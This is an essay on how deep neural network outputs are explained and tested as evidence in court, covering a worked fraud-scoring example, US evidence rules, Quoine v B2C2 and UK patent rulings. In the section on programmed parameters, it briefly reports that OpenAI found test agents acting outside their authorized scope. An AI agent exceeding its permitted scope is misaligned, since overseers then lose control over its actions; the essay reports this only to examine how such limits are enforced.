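# Explaining Deep Neural Networks in Court: Black-Box Outputs and Legal Proof

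## How a deep network produces an output, and what a court asks of evidence

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Programmers write a procedure that adjusts numbers inside the network, called weights, until its outputs on a large set of examples come close to the desired ones. They do not write the rules that connect input to output. These networks recognize faces, read medical scans, steer vehicles and write text, and their outputs reach courts both as evidence and as the subject of lawsuits. *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (Baker and Hobart, 2025), a chapter of the manual on scientific evidence for United States judges, reports that at least 75 countries use facial recognition for security and policing. Between 2011 and 2019, the FBI ran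 its own facial recognition searches more than 390,000 times.

A person against whom such an output is used will usually want to know why the system produced it. Even the engineers who built a deep network find that question hard to answer, and lawyers and computer scientists disagree about how much this difficulty matters. Some would reject an output that nobody can explain. Others think an explanation can be produced afterwards or found by studying the network's internals, and still others would rely on testing instead of an explanation. The relevant law is mostly American federal law. Many of the leading cases concern conventional software rather than neural networks, so their lessons apply only partly here.

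### From input to output

A network has an input layer, one or more hidden layers and an output layer, each made of computing units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a learned weight, adds the products and a learned constant (counted here among the weights), and applies a fixed function to the total. A common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear function such as this, each output would be a single weighted sum of the inputs, however many layers the network had. Baker and Hobart call a network "deep" only if it has three or more hidden layers.

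A constructed example with one hidden layer shows the whole computation. Suppose a bank uses a network to score transfers for fraud from two facts, each coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. The first is whether the transfer came from a device new to the account, and the second is whether the customer has paid this recipient before. For this transfer, the device is new (1) and the customer has not paid the recipient before (0). The network has two hidden units, A and B.

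- Unit A: ReLU(0.8·1 − 0.5·0 + 0.1) = 0.9
- Unit B: ReLU(−0.4·1 + 0.9·0 + 0.2) = ReLU(−0.2) = 0
- Score: 1.5·0.9 − 1.0·0 − 0.6 = 0.75
- Probability of fraud: 1 / (1 + e^−0.75) ≈ 0.68

These lines include everything the network did, and anyone with a pocket calculator can check them. But they contain no reason to suspect the transfer, because neither 0.8 nor 1.5 is a fact about devices or fraud. The arithmetic also doesn't establish that the output is a probability, since the last formula turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. The bank could learn whether 68 of every 100 transfers with this score are fraudulent only by checking such transfers.

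The weights come from training. The usual method, gradient descent, starts from more or less random weights, runs an example through the network and measures the error with a formula called the loss. Calculus then shows in which direction and how fast the loss would change with a small change in each weight, and the program adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. Suppose the transfer above was fraudulent, so that the right answer was 1. With a standard loss and a step size of 0.1, the weight 1.5 rises to about 1.53, the weight 0.8 to about 0.85, and the constants 0.1 and −0.6 to about 0.15 and −0.57. The other five weights don't change, because a zero in the calculation canceled their effect on the output for this example. The network now gives about 0.72 for the same transfer. Training repeats this step over a great many examples, so each weight is the result of many small corrections,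 none of which anyone chose for a reason specific to that weight.

The toy network has nine weights, while OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released with its weights in 2025, has about a trillion and uses about 32 billion of them to produce each token (a word or piece of a word). A person checking one multiplication a second would need about a thousand years to check the calculation for a single token. The companies behind the leading commercial models mostly do not publish their weight counts.

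A deep network is hard to explain because its weights mean nothing to a reader, even though its owner can print out every one. This is as true of a network whose weights have been frozen for a year as of one that is still changing. Judges may get a slightly wrong idea of the difficulty from Baker and Hobart, who write that engineers may be unable to tell what a network is weighing because the machine "is learning and adjusting as it goes". Some systems do change in use, but that creates a separate problem of establishing which version produced the output in dispute.

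### Five things people call an explanation

The calculation above is one kind of explanation, an *arithmetic trace*. It is complete, and it is faithful, meaning that it shows what produced the output. For a large network, it is also useless to a human reader. This is presumably what Baker and Hobart mean when they warn that a transparent system may still not be explainable if the transparency takes the form of equations.

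More often a litigant who asks for an explanation wants to know which inputs mattered. One way to find out is to change an input and run the network again. The fraud probability would have fallen from 0.68 to 0.33 if the customer had paid the recipient before, and to 0.34 if the device had been familiar. Both facts mattered, but the trace does not make this obvious, because the second input was zero and contributed nothing to any of the sums. In real cases, the inputs that matter can be more surprising. Baker and Hobart retell the story of a Stanford algorithm that read chest X-rays for tuberculosis. Outside reviewers found that it used marks at the edge of the image that showed the type of X-ray machine, and raised its score when the machine was portable. Hospitals use portable machines on patients who are already ill, so the marks were informative even though they showed nothing about the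 patients' lungs.

A further sense is *what the internal parts compute*. Two yes-or-no inputs allow only four cases, so one can try them all. Unit A gives 0.9 when a new device pays a new recipient and at most 0.4 otherwise. Unit B gives at least 0.7 when the recipient is familiar and at most 0.2 when the recipient is new. In the output layer, A raises the probability of fraud and B lowers it, and the probability passes one half only when a new device pays a new recipient. A fraud investigator could recognize and dispute that rule, although no line of the program contains it. Nobody can try every possible input to a network that takes photographs, and whether researchers can recover such rules from large networks by other means is contested.

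People also explain an output by *how the system was trained*, including what data it used, who labeled the data, and how success was measured. This kind of explanation is good at accounting for tendencies. For example, Baker and Hobart imagine a university that trains an admissions algorithm on records from the 1960s, when many American colleges did not accept women, and gets a system that does not recommend women. But explaining how the system was trained seldom settles why it turned down a particular applicant.

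Finally, there are *the reasons to believe the output*, such as a record of right answers on similar cases or a separate check of this particular result. These reasons can be strong even when nobody understands the inside of the system. A complete trace does not guarantee them, since the bank's four lines of arithmetic would be just as correct if the weights were randomly generated.

Much confusion in legal writing comes from sliding between these senses, and the legal requirements also use more than one. *The black box problem revisited* (Brożek, Furman and colleagues, 2023) cites a classification by Bibal and colleagues of what European rules on private automated decisions may oblige a company to reveal: the main features used, all the features used in a decision, the way the features combined, or the whole model. The first two concern the inputs that mattered, while a company could satisfy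 the last, read literally, by handing over a file of weights. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers a more useful division in its four principles of explainable AI, which Baker and Hobart summarize for judges. A system should give evidence or reasons for its output; the recipient should be able to understand them; they should correctly reflect how the system reached the output; and the system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when confidence in its output is sufficient. For a court, the separation of understanding from correctness is probably the most important part, since a clear and persuasive explanation may be false.

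### Kinds of opacity

People may be unable to explain an output for different reasons, which call for different remedies. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes opacity caused by deliberate corporate or state secrecy, by technical illiteracy, and by the characteristics of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which they operate. Courts have long experience with the first two. A judge can order a party to disclose a trade secret under a protective order, which limits who may see it, and Baker and Hobart are sceptical of parties who claim that they cannot reveal their algorithms even to the court. A party that lacks technical expertise can hire an expert, if it can afford one.

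Neither remedy makes the computation itself less opaque, because full access gives an expert a trillion weights but no explanation of how they produce an output. *Opacity* (2021), a chapter in a book on AI regulation called *We, the Robots?*, makes the same distinction between systems that experts or a disclosure order can make transparent and systems that are "naturally opaque". It argues that the distinction matters legally because a sentencing algorithm might produce just results for convicted people as a group, yet a defendant is right to challenge a result unless someone can explain in court why it is just in that defendant's case.

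Brożek and colleagues think that worry is overdone. They divide the "black box problem" into four problems and accept only two as genuine. The *opacity problem* is that nobody knows which pattern the algorithm relied on or what steps it took to reach its result. They dismiss it by comparing algorithms with judges. Psychology suggests that people make most decisions unconsciously, and science has only a tentative outline of how the mind works, whereas engineers know how a learning algorithm works "even if we cannot explain why they have arrived at a particular decision". They also dismiss the *justification problem*, which is that lawyers expect a decision to rest on reasons. They argue that human reasons often come after the decision, and that a system could likewise search for a legal justification for a result it had already reached and reject the result if it found none.

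On this view, the remaining problems are psychological. The *strangeness problem* is that people understand decisions through beliefs, desires and intentions, and cannot see an algorithm as having any. The *unpredictability problem* is that people dislike surprises, while the point of machine learning is to find what people would have missed. An imaginary deep network that adds whole numbers up to 100 and has been right several million times illustrates the second problem. Nobody would question it, the argument goes, because its answers are the ones people expect.

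Their argument is about machines that decide legal cases, and it is weaker when applied to machines that supply evidence. A legal ruling can rest on reasons found afterwards because those reasons are legal arguments, which a higher court can assess whatever the judge was thinking. Whether a face in a video is the defendant's is a question of fact, and a justification composed afterwards supports the identification only if it includes something relevant to whose face it is. The comparison with human minds also leaves out that a witness can answer questions under oath, though how well cross-examination exposes the real causes of a witness's belief is open to doubt. A simpler reason why nobody questions the adding machine is that anyone can do the sum. The argument also concedes that engineers know how the algorithm works but not why it reached a particular result. Most of what a litigant wants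 to know is which inputs mattered to that result, and a description of the training procedure doesn't answer that.

### What the judge decides and what the jury decides

American evidence law assesses proof in two stages. The judge first decides *admissibility*, which is whether the fact-finder (the jury, or the judge in a trial without one) may consider an item at all. The fact-finder then decides an admitted item's *probative force*, which is how strongly it supports a conclusion. The *burden of proof* determines which side loses if the evidence falls short. In most civil cases the claimant must show that the claim is more likely true than not, and in a criminal case the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. An item of evidence need not meet that standard by itself to be admissible, so the bank's score of 0.68 could go to a jury as one item among several.

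Relevance is easy to establish. Under Rule 401 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an item is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. Baker and Hobart observe that most AI applications are tools for estimating probabilities, so they meet this test almost by definition. Rule 403 lets the judge exclude relevant evidence when dangers such as unfair prejudice, confusion or delay substantially outweigh its probative value. AI evidence raises such dangers because a jury may trust a computer's output more than it should, and a dispute over training data can become a lengthy side issue.

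For expert evidence there is a further test, and it has changed over time. In *Frye v. United States* (1923) a federal appeals court in Washington refused to admit an early lie-detector test based on blood pressure. It held that a scientific technique must have gained "general acceptance" in its field, and some states still apply that standard. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) the Supreme Court replaced it for the federal courts with an inquiry into reliability by the judge. The Court listed factors that a judge may consider:

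- whether anyone can test the technique, and has
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate
- whether standards control its operation
- how widely the relevant scientific community accepts it

Both tests are awkward to apply to a neural network. Under *Frye*, a court has to decide what the field must accept. Computer scientists accept neural networks in general, but that is almost no evidence that one bank's fraud model is reliable. Under *Daubert*, the court has to decide what to test, and Baker, Hobart and Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI for Judges*, list the candidates: the sensors, the algorithm, the mathematics behind it, the training data, the training method, or the system as a whole. They also ask whether an application consisting only of coded equations counts as "scientific". The answer should matter little in federal court, because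 the Supreme Court extended the judge's duty to technical and other specialized knowledge in *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999). When Baker and Hobart wrote their chapter for the judges' manual, they knew of no court that had applied the *Daubert* factors to AI.

The governing text is now Rule 702, *Testimony by Expert Witnesses* (2023). The proponent, the party offering the testimony, must show the judge that, more likely than not, the expert's knowledge will help the fact-finder, the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, it comes from reliable principles and methods, and the opinion "reflects a reliable application" of those methods to the facts of the case. The phrase "more likely than not" entered the rule on December 1, 2023. JD Supra's *Clarifying the District Court's "Gatekeeping" Responsibility* treats this as a clarification, not a substantive change. The rules committee's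 reporter explains in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024) that some lower courts had been treating defects in reliability as questions of weight for the jury, and that the amendment rejects this approach.

The last of the four requirements is likely to cause the most trouble for opaque systems. Good results on test cases help show that the method is reliable, but the proponent must also show that it worked reliably on the facts of the case. There is no agreement on what could show this for a network that nobody can read. A ruling on this point can end a case. An earlier edition of the Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* says that plaintiffs who lose their expert proof on a crucial issue cannot win and usually never reach a jury.

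Authentication is a separate and lower requirement. Under Rule 901, the proponent needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that an item is what the proponent claims it is. For the bank's printout, that means evidence that this program gave 0.68 for this transfer on this date. The printout can be authentic even if the score is worthless. The distinction is slightly less clear for machine records, because a party may authenticate them by showing that the process "produces an accurate result". Rule 902(13), added in 2017, lets a qualified person certify this in writing instead of testifying. Baker and colleagues point out that judges will have to decide who is qualified, and the candidates they list range from the software engineer to the chief executive. Under the committee's note to the rule, the certificate establishes only authenticity, and the opponent can still object on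 other grounds. Rule 702 covers testimony by a witness, but a party may offer a machine's output without an expert, a gap that the drafters of a proposed Rule 707 had in mind.

### Evidence from a network, and disputes about one

In some cases the dispute is about the network's own behaviour, rather than something its output is used to prove, such as fraud or a person's identity. A pedestrian might sue over a collision with a driverless car, or a job applicant might claim that a hiring system marked her down because of her sex. Baker and Hobart cite *Gonzalez v. Google* and *Twitter v. Taamneh*, which reached the Supreme Court in 2023 and concerned algorithms that recommend content on social media.

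The difference affects what a judge can do about opacity. When a party offers an output as evidence, the judge can exclude it, and the case goes on with whatever other proof there is. The judge doesn't have that option when the case is about the system itself, as with the car. In an ordinary civil claim, the injured person has to prove what the system did and perhaps why, and may have no access to the weights, the training data or the logs. Any expert who offers to explain the network's behaviour must also satisfy Rule 702, so the court will examine the method of explanation too.

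The two kinds of case also call for different explanations. If the bank offers its score to prove that a customer committed fraud, the court mainly needs reasons to believe the score. If the customer sues because the bank's system blocks transfers by people of her nationality, the court needs to know which inputs affected the system's decisions, and a good record of catching fraud doesn't show that. Some lawsuits involve both. Suppose a doctor relies on an AI reading of a scan, misses a tumour and is sued for malpractice. The reading may be both evidence of what a careful doctor would have concluded and the alleged mistake.

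## The claim that a system cannot exceed its programmed parameters

People who find the talk of black boxes overblown often argue that a computer does only what its programmers told it to do, so a system cannot exceed its programmed parameters. If they are right, a court can treat a neural network much like a pocket calculator. An expert can read the program and report what it does, and the people who wrote it are responsible for the results.

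*Clarifying Assumptions About Artificial Intelligence Before Revolutionising Patent Law* (Kim, Alber and colleagues, 2022) gives a serious form of this argument. It points out that a learning algorithm fits the standard definition of an algorithm, because it takes an input, produces an output and stops after a finite number of steps, each precise and simple enough for a person to carry out with pencil and paper. No computer, conventional or quantum, can depart from the algorithm it runs. The designer knows what the machine should be doing at every step of training, even though the process may look to an outsider as if it runs by itself. On this view, a surprising output reveals a gap in someone's knowledge, and there is no need to suppose that the machine departed from its algorithm. The toy network that scored bank transfers for fraud supports this view, since four lines of arithmetic fully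 determined its probability of 0.68.

All of that is correct, but people draw conclusions from it that don't follow, because the sentence about programmed parameters has at least four meanings:

- *Fixed output*: the code, the weights, the input and any random seed (the number from which a program generates its apparently random numbers) together determine the output.
- *Written rule*: people wrote the rule that connects inputs to outputs.
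- *Foresight*: the makers could foresee what the system would do.
- *Kept limits*: the system stays within the task and permissions that people gave it.

### Testing the four readings

The fixed-output reading is true by definition. If two runs with the same code, weights, input and seed gave different outputs, something else must have affected the result and should be added to the list. For example, large models run on chips that add many numbers at once and round the sums, so a change in the order of addition can alter the last digits and occasionally the output. Some programs take their random numbers from physical noise, so there is no seed to record. Kim (2024), in *What Is Emerging in Artificial Intelligence Systems?*, defends the view that networks are deterministic but admits that reproducing a run may be unfeasible in such cases.

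If "programmed parameters" means rules written by a programmer, the claim is false of a trained network, and Kim and colleagues accept this. They use the equation 4x = 16 to illustrate what the machine still has to find. A program could try every value of x, learn from solved examples, or guess x and keep adjusting it to bring 4x closer to 16. In each case, the programmer has completely specified the problem, and the program only has to find the answer.

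Training differs from solving the equation in a way that matters in court. The equation has one solution, which anyone can check, whereas many sets of weights usually fit the training examples equally well. Suppose the bank's training examples included no transfer from a new device to a familiar recipient. The toy network gives such a transfer a fraud probability of 0.33. Changing the weight between the new-device input and hidden unit B from −0.4 to −1.1 raises that probability to 0.50 but leaves the outputs for the other three combinations of inputs exactly the same. Both versions fit the examples equally well, so the instruction to reduce the error gives no reason to prefer either.

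Training might never change that weight. The weight can affect the output only when the device is new and unit B is active, and unit B is off in the examples with a new device. If unit B stayed off in those examples throughout training, the weight kept its random starting value. Nobody decided that the customer's score should be 0.33 rather than 0.50.

Developers may foresee only some of a system's behavior. The bank's engineers may know how often the network was wrong on test cases, but they usually don't know what it will output for an unusual transfer until they run it. The designers of the chest X-ray algorithm presumably didn't foresee that it would raise its score for images from portable machines.

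Whether a system stays within its limits is an empirical question, and the answer depends on what enforces them. Ordinary code enforces some limits. For example, the last formula in the bank's network cannot give a probability above 1, whatever the weights are. Other limits exist only as a sentence in an operator's typed instructions, or as behaviour that training rewarded. A typed instruction is one more input to the network, and its effect depends on the weights. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that agents it was testing (AI systems that carry out tasks by operating software) had acted outside their authorized scope in July. Fixed output holds whether or not a system stays within its authorized scope.

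The word "parameter" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In machine-learning papers a parameter is a weight, while in everyday speech it is a limit. The argument is that the parameters determine what a system does and people set the parameters, so the system stays within the parameters that people set. The first premise is about weights, but the conclusion is about limits. The second premise is false of weights, because the training process sets them. It is true of what engineers call hyperparameters, such as the number of layers and the size of each training step, which people choose before training starts. A network can compute only with the weights it has, but this doesn't establish whether those weights keep it within the limits its designer intended.

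### From Lovelace to Samuel

The dispute predates electronic computers. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. To guard against exaggerated ideas of its powers, she wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". The engine was to read its instructions from punched cards, and a person had to work out those instructions, so any output they fixed also followed a rule that a person had written. Lovelace did not claim that this person would know the results in advance, and she expected the engine's work to throw new light on mathematics.

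In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing discussed Ada Lovelace's remark, which some people understood to mean that a machine can never surprise us. He replied that machines often surprised him, largely because he had not calculated carefully enough what they would do. In his view, the objection rests on the false assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. He expected critics to answer that his surprise was no credit to the machine. That may be a fair point about whether machines can think, but it doesn't support the claim that makers can always foresee what their machines will do.

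Turing also saw that learning would make a machine's behaviour harder to predict. He wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He explained that a machine with fixed rules can still learn because learning changes only lesser, more temporary rules. Similarly, training a modern network changes its weights but not its code.

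By then Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, was working on a program that played checkers. It looked several moves ahead and scored the resulting positions by adding up features of the board, each multiplied by a weight. Samuel supplied a list of 38 features, of which the program used 16 at a time, but he didn't supply the weights. One copy of the program played against another and adjusted its weights after each move to bring its score for a position closer to the score it got by looking further ahead. It also replaced features that seemed useless with others from the list. When the learning copy won, the other copy adopted its scoring method. Samuel reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) that a program could learn in 8 or 10 hours of play to beat the person who wrote it. He used the word "parameters" for the features of the board, which differs from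 both of the word's current meanings.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener cited game-playing programs of this kind in the journal *Science* in May 1960. He argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers" and may be dangerous for that reason. Because machines can act faster than people can judge their actions, he wrote, users should be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. Samuel replied in the same journal that September, in a paper subtitled *A Refutation*. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In his view, any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by the programmer's rules, and even a program that rewrote its own rules would do so only because someone had specified how.

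Samuel and Wiener hardly disagreed about the facts. Samuel argued that a machine's output is fixed and that machines have no will, while Wiener argued that designers can lose foresight and control. Nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in, provided that "put in" covers everything that follows from the input, however long the derivation. In that sense, Samuel had put in winning moves that he could not have found himself. His program also illustrates a limit that learning cannot change. The code that listed the available moves listed only legal ones, so the program could not cheat, however well it learned to play.

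### The programmer's knowledge in *Quoine v B2C2*

The claim came up in the Singapore courts in a case about conventional trading software, not a neural network. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded there through a program that Maxime Boonen, one of B2C2's directors, had designed almost alone. The program calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. In case the exchange ran out of orders, Boonen added a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for 1 ether, another cryptocurrency.

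In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but failed to update its own pricing program, which lost access to outside market prices. The number of orders on the exchange fell. Quoine's software then calculated that two customers might be unable to repay the ether they had borrowed, and automatically bought ether for them at B2C2's fallback price, the best available. In 13 trades the customers' accounts paid about 3,092 bitcoin for about 309 ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades when it noticed them the next day, and B2C2 sued.

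Quoine argued that the customers had traded by mistake. Under Singapore law, a party can escape a contract that rests on a fundamental mistake about its terms if the other side knew of the mistake, or should have known of it and acted unconscionably. No human knew of these trades until the computers had made them, so the Singapore International Commercial Court (2019) asked what Boonen had known when he wrote the program. The judge called the programs deterministic, meaning that they "do and only do what they have been programmed to do", and compared them with a kitchen blender. He ruled for B2C2, finding that Boonen had added the fallback price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and had not believed that only a mistaken trader would pay it.

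The majority in the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) also looked to the programmer's knowledge, but it extended the relevant period up to the moment of the contract. Otherwise, someone who learned of a mistake after writing the code could let the program run to profit from it and escape the consequences. Jonathan Mance, who described computers as "outworkers, not overlords", dissented. He would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the circumstances, and he noted that Boonen had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown".

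The majority also shifts between the two readings, though harmlessly in this case. The Singapore Court of Appeal defined a deterministic algorithm as one that always gives the same output for the same input, which is the fixed-output reading. It then said that such a program can do only what its programmer programmed it to do and is "bound by the parameters set by the programmer", which is the written-rule reading. That was a fair description of B2C2's program, because Boonen had set the fallback price and the other rules. But a trained network with frozen weights can also give the same output for the same input every time, and no programmer set its weights. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article about mistake in Singapore contract law, shifts between the readings in the same way. It defines deterministic algorithms by their repeatable outputs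 and then describes them as applying "pre-programmed rules to reach pre-set conclusions". A judge who relied on this way of dividing algorithms would class a frozen network with Boonen's program and look for a programmer's reason that never existed.

The case is also good evidence against the foresight reading, even for software that a person can read line by line. Both sides' programs ran as written, yet Boonen could have foreseen the trades only by foreseeing what the majority called "a perfect storm of events". Experts could explain afterwards exactly how the programs had produced the trades, but the outcome depended on what Boonen knew and why he chose his price, which the judge learned from his testimony.

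The trial judge expressly left artificial intelligence for later cases. If a court did extend the test to a network, the nearest equivalent of Boonen's choice would probably be the choice of training data, the error to reduce, and the limits enforced by ordinary code. Under the appeal court's longer period, a company that saw its network quote absurd prices in tests and deployed it anyway would have relevant knowledge, even if nobody had written the rule behind those prices.

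### Is a network a program?

British judges have disagreed about whether a neural network counts as a program. Emotional Perception AI applied for a patent on a system that uses a network to recommend music or other media likely to produce a similar emotional response. The UK Intellectual Property Office refused the application because European and British patent law excludes "programs for computers … as such".

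The High Court allowed the company's appeal in 2023. The law firm CMS's *Emotional perception reaches the top* recounts that the judge, Mann, distinguished the program that trains a network from the trained network, which in his view applies its own weights to produce outputs without relying on a programmer's instructions. The Court of Appeal reversed him in 2024. Lord Justice Birss treated anything that processes information as a computer and, according to CMS, held that the weights form a set of instructions because they determine how the network processes information. On that reasoning, a network is both a computer and a program.

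In February 2026 the UK Supreme Court also held, in *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026), that a network is a program, though for somewhat different reasons. The justices defined a program as a set of instructions that any kind of computer can follow to manipulate data in a desired way. Engineers can run the same network on many types of hardware, so the network itself cannot be hardware. According to the headnotes in IPPT's *Artificial Neural Networks are "programs for computers"* (2026), the ruling covers even a network whose frozen weights are built into a circuit, and the justices saw no reason for the law to distinguish instructions created by a computer from those created by a human.

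The company still won its appeal. The UK Supreme Court abandoned the approach that English courts had followed for 20 years and adopted the European Patent Office's approach. Under that approach, a claim that involves any physical hardware is not a claim to a program "as such". The court sent the application back to the UK patent office, which must filter out the features that do not contribute to the invention's technical character and then apply the remaining tests for a patent.

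Hannah Yee-Fen Lim, a law professor in Singapore, had criticized the Court of Appeal's version. NTU's *When Courts Misunderstand AI in the Age of Neural Networks* (2025) summarizes her two objections: a network is not itself a computer, because it is a mathematical model that does nothing until a machine runs it, and weights are data produced by a computation, not instructions to a machine. The Supreme Court's reasoning is consistent with her first objection, but the court rejected the second.

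The second objection is partly right, because the software that runs a network stores the weights as data and can run a different network by loading different weights. But software often treats a person's instructions as data. For example, spreadsheet software treats a formula as data, although the person who typed it meant it as an instruction. Changing the weight 1.5 in the bank's network to −1.5 would lower the fraud probability for the suspicious transfer from 0.68 to about 0.12 without changing any code. Any explanation of why the machine treats that transfer as it does therefore has to include the weights. For evidence, the more useful part of Lim's distinction is that a person can be asked why they wrote an instruction, but nobody can give such a reason for a number produced by training.

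Under the ruling, it is therefore correct, at least in British patent law, to say that a network does what its program instructs. This does not mean that a person wrote those instructions, since the justices treated their origin as irrelevant. They were interpreting one phrase in a patent exclusion and did not want to tie it to a technology that is common today. They did not need to consider whether a network's outputs are reliable or what its makers could foresee, and they did not decide whether the English presumption that computers work properly should extend to networks.

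### Emergence without mystery

Kim argues against inferring that something new has appeared inside a machine just because nobody wrote the rule it follows. The argument distinguishes two kinds of emergence, which is the appearance in a whole of properties that its parts lack. In *strong* emergence, the whole has new causal powers that act on its parts. In *weak* emergence, the new property comes entirely from how the parts interact. For example, a house gives shelter although a single brick does not, and completing the house adds no extra force.

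Kim finds only weak emergence in neural networks. A trained network can recognize a face or predict the next word, which a single unit cannot do, but this ability comes from the numbers and the rules for combining them. The network cannot depart from what these determine. Kim takes "black box" to mean that people have limited insight into how the numbers relate to meaning. On Kim's account, attributing a human-like personality to such a system is as bizarre as attributing one to a growing crystal.

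Kim's argument is a good answer to people who think unpredictability is a sign of a will, but it is less useful to a litigant. When Kim writes that the parts "exhaustively" explain the network's ability, the explanation is only a trace of the network's arithmetic.

Dean Ball starts from much the same facts in Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"* and draws a gloomier conclusion. He describes networks as grown more than designed, and borrows Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which is that for some systems, even someone with complete information has to carry out the whole computation to learn what the system will do. Ball therefore suspects that people will never be able to fully explain neural networks. This conjecture rests largely on comparisons with markets and evolution, and it does not hold for every network, since researchers have worked out the method that a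 small network learned for modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces). Irreducibility would also be less of an obstacle in court than it sounds, because an expert with the right files can run the system.

The opposite mistake is to say that a machine programs itself, an idea that also appears in the drafters' note to the proposed Rule 707. People chose the bank network's two inputs, two hidden units, examples and measure of error, and decided that the result was good enough to use on customers, even though nobody chose the weight of −0.4. Kim and colleagues call human input decisive for this reason. They wanted to show that people who use machine learning can still be the inventors of what they produce, and their argument didn't depend on whether those people could foresee the weights.

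In litigation, talk of self-programming can obscure who the witnesses are. The people who labeled the data or approved the system can testify about what they did, even if none of them can explain why the network gave a particular output. Kim similarly recommends that law in general stop looking for an agent in the machine and examine human causes that have become "increasingly dispersed and distanced".

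### When reading the code settles a dispute

Fixed output is most useful when the parties disagree about whether a system produced a particular result. If someone has kept the code, the weights, the input and the seed, an expert can run the system again and compare the results. A match is strong evidence that the recorded result is authentic, though not that it is correct. If the results differ, either the record is wrong or something that affected the original run is missing, such as an earlier version of the weights. A company that overwrites its weights with every update may be unable to offer this evidence.

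Where people did write the rule, reading the code can settle much more. An expert who read Boonen's program could tell a court that it would offer ether at 10 bitcoin when orders ran out, and why. The same is true of the ordinary software around a network, and a dispute about a network may turn out to be about that software. Suppose the bank meant to block transfers that score above 0.9, but a programmer typed 0.6. That error fully explains why the bank blocked the customer's transfer, which scored 0.68, and nobody needs to understand the weights. Reading the code could also reveal that the program fed the two inputs to the network in the wrong order. If the surrounding software works correctly and the customer asks why the score was 0.68, reading the code can't explain it further, and the experts have to examine the weights, experiment with changed inputs, or use test results.

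Disputes about foresight call for evidence of what people at the company knew, and when, such as test reports, complaints from earlier customers and internal emails. The code may help if a programmer left comments in it, but the court learned more from Boonen's own explanation of his fallback price than from the price itself. Neither the fact that a system learned a behaviour nor the fact that it ran as programmed proves whether the company knew of the danger.

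In a dispute about a system's limits, an expert should first find out what was supposed to enforce them. If ordinary code did, reading it may prove that the system could not have done the alleged act, as Samuel's list of legal moves would prove that his program made no illegal ones. The expert would also have to confirm that the code was in use at the time and could not be bypassed. If the limit was only an instruction to the network, or something that training encouraged, the proof has to come from logs of what the system did and tests of how often it stays within the limit. A witness who testifies that a system "could not" have exceeded its limits should be able to point to the code that would have stopped it.

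## The view that an output nobody can explain should not count as proof

If experts have read the code and still cannot say why a network gave its output, a court could refuse to treat the output as evidence. *The Right to a Glass Box* (2024), by the Duke University law professor Brandon Garrett and computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, makes the fullest case for doing so in criminal trials. They call a system a *black box* if it is too complex for people to understand or if its owner conceals how it works. A *glass box* is an interpretable model, meaning a person can see which facts it used in a particular case and how it combined them. Garrett and Rudin would presume that only glass boxes belong in criminal justice and require the government to justify any exception. The Regulatory Review's *The Dangers of AI in the Courtroom* (2025), a summary of their article, gives national security as an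 area where the government might justify one.

### Why an unexplained output is hard to contest

The argument has four steps:

1. A party must be able to contest the evidence against it.
2. Contesting a machine's output means finding out whether the machine went wrong in this case, because a good general record is compatible with an error here.
3. If nobody can explain how the machine reached the output, such an error stays hidden.
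4. The judge should therefore exclude the output, above all when the accused could go to prison.

American criminal law strongly supports the right to contest evidence. Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors must disclose evidence that favors the accused, including evidence that undermines their own witnesses. The Sixth Amendment gives the accused the right to confront adverse witnesses and to have a competent lawyer. Garrett and Rudin argue that these rights mean little if nobody can tell the defense lawyer what an AI system relied on. They add that a prosecutor who cannot explain how the system worked will struggle to show that the expert applied a reliable method reliably, as Rule 702 requires.

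A New Mexico checklist that they reproduce shows how a defendant can contest a score. It rates the risk that a defendant will commit a new crime before trial, on a scale up to 13. A defendant gets 2 points for being 22 or younger, 3 for a charge that was already pending, 1 for a prior misdemeanor conviction, 1 for one missed court date in the past two years, and so on. A 21-year-old to whom all four items apply scores 7. If the pending charge belongs to another man with the same name, the defendant's lawyer can prove it and the score falls to 4. A lawyer who received only the number 7 would not know that the charge was worth checking.

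However, disclosure could also reveal an error of this kind. A lawyer who has the list of inputs and can run the system again without the pending charge can see how much the mistake changed the output, even if nobody can interpret the model. Most of the errors that Garrett and Rudin describe in real cases were of this kind or went unnoticed because of secrecy. Clerks mistyped inputs to COMPAS, a commercial program that scores the risk of reoffending. Officials in Broward County, Florida, apparently used the wrong version of it for years. Outside experts found serious flaws in New York City's program for interpreting mixed DNA samples after a federal judge ordered the city to disclose the code. The New York program was conventional software, and the company that sells COMPAS keeps its formula secret, so these cases show little about neural networks.

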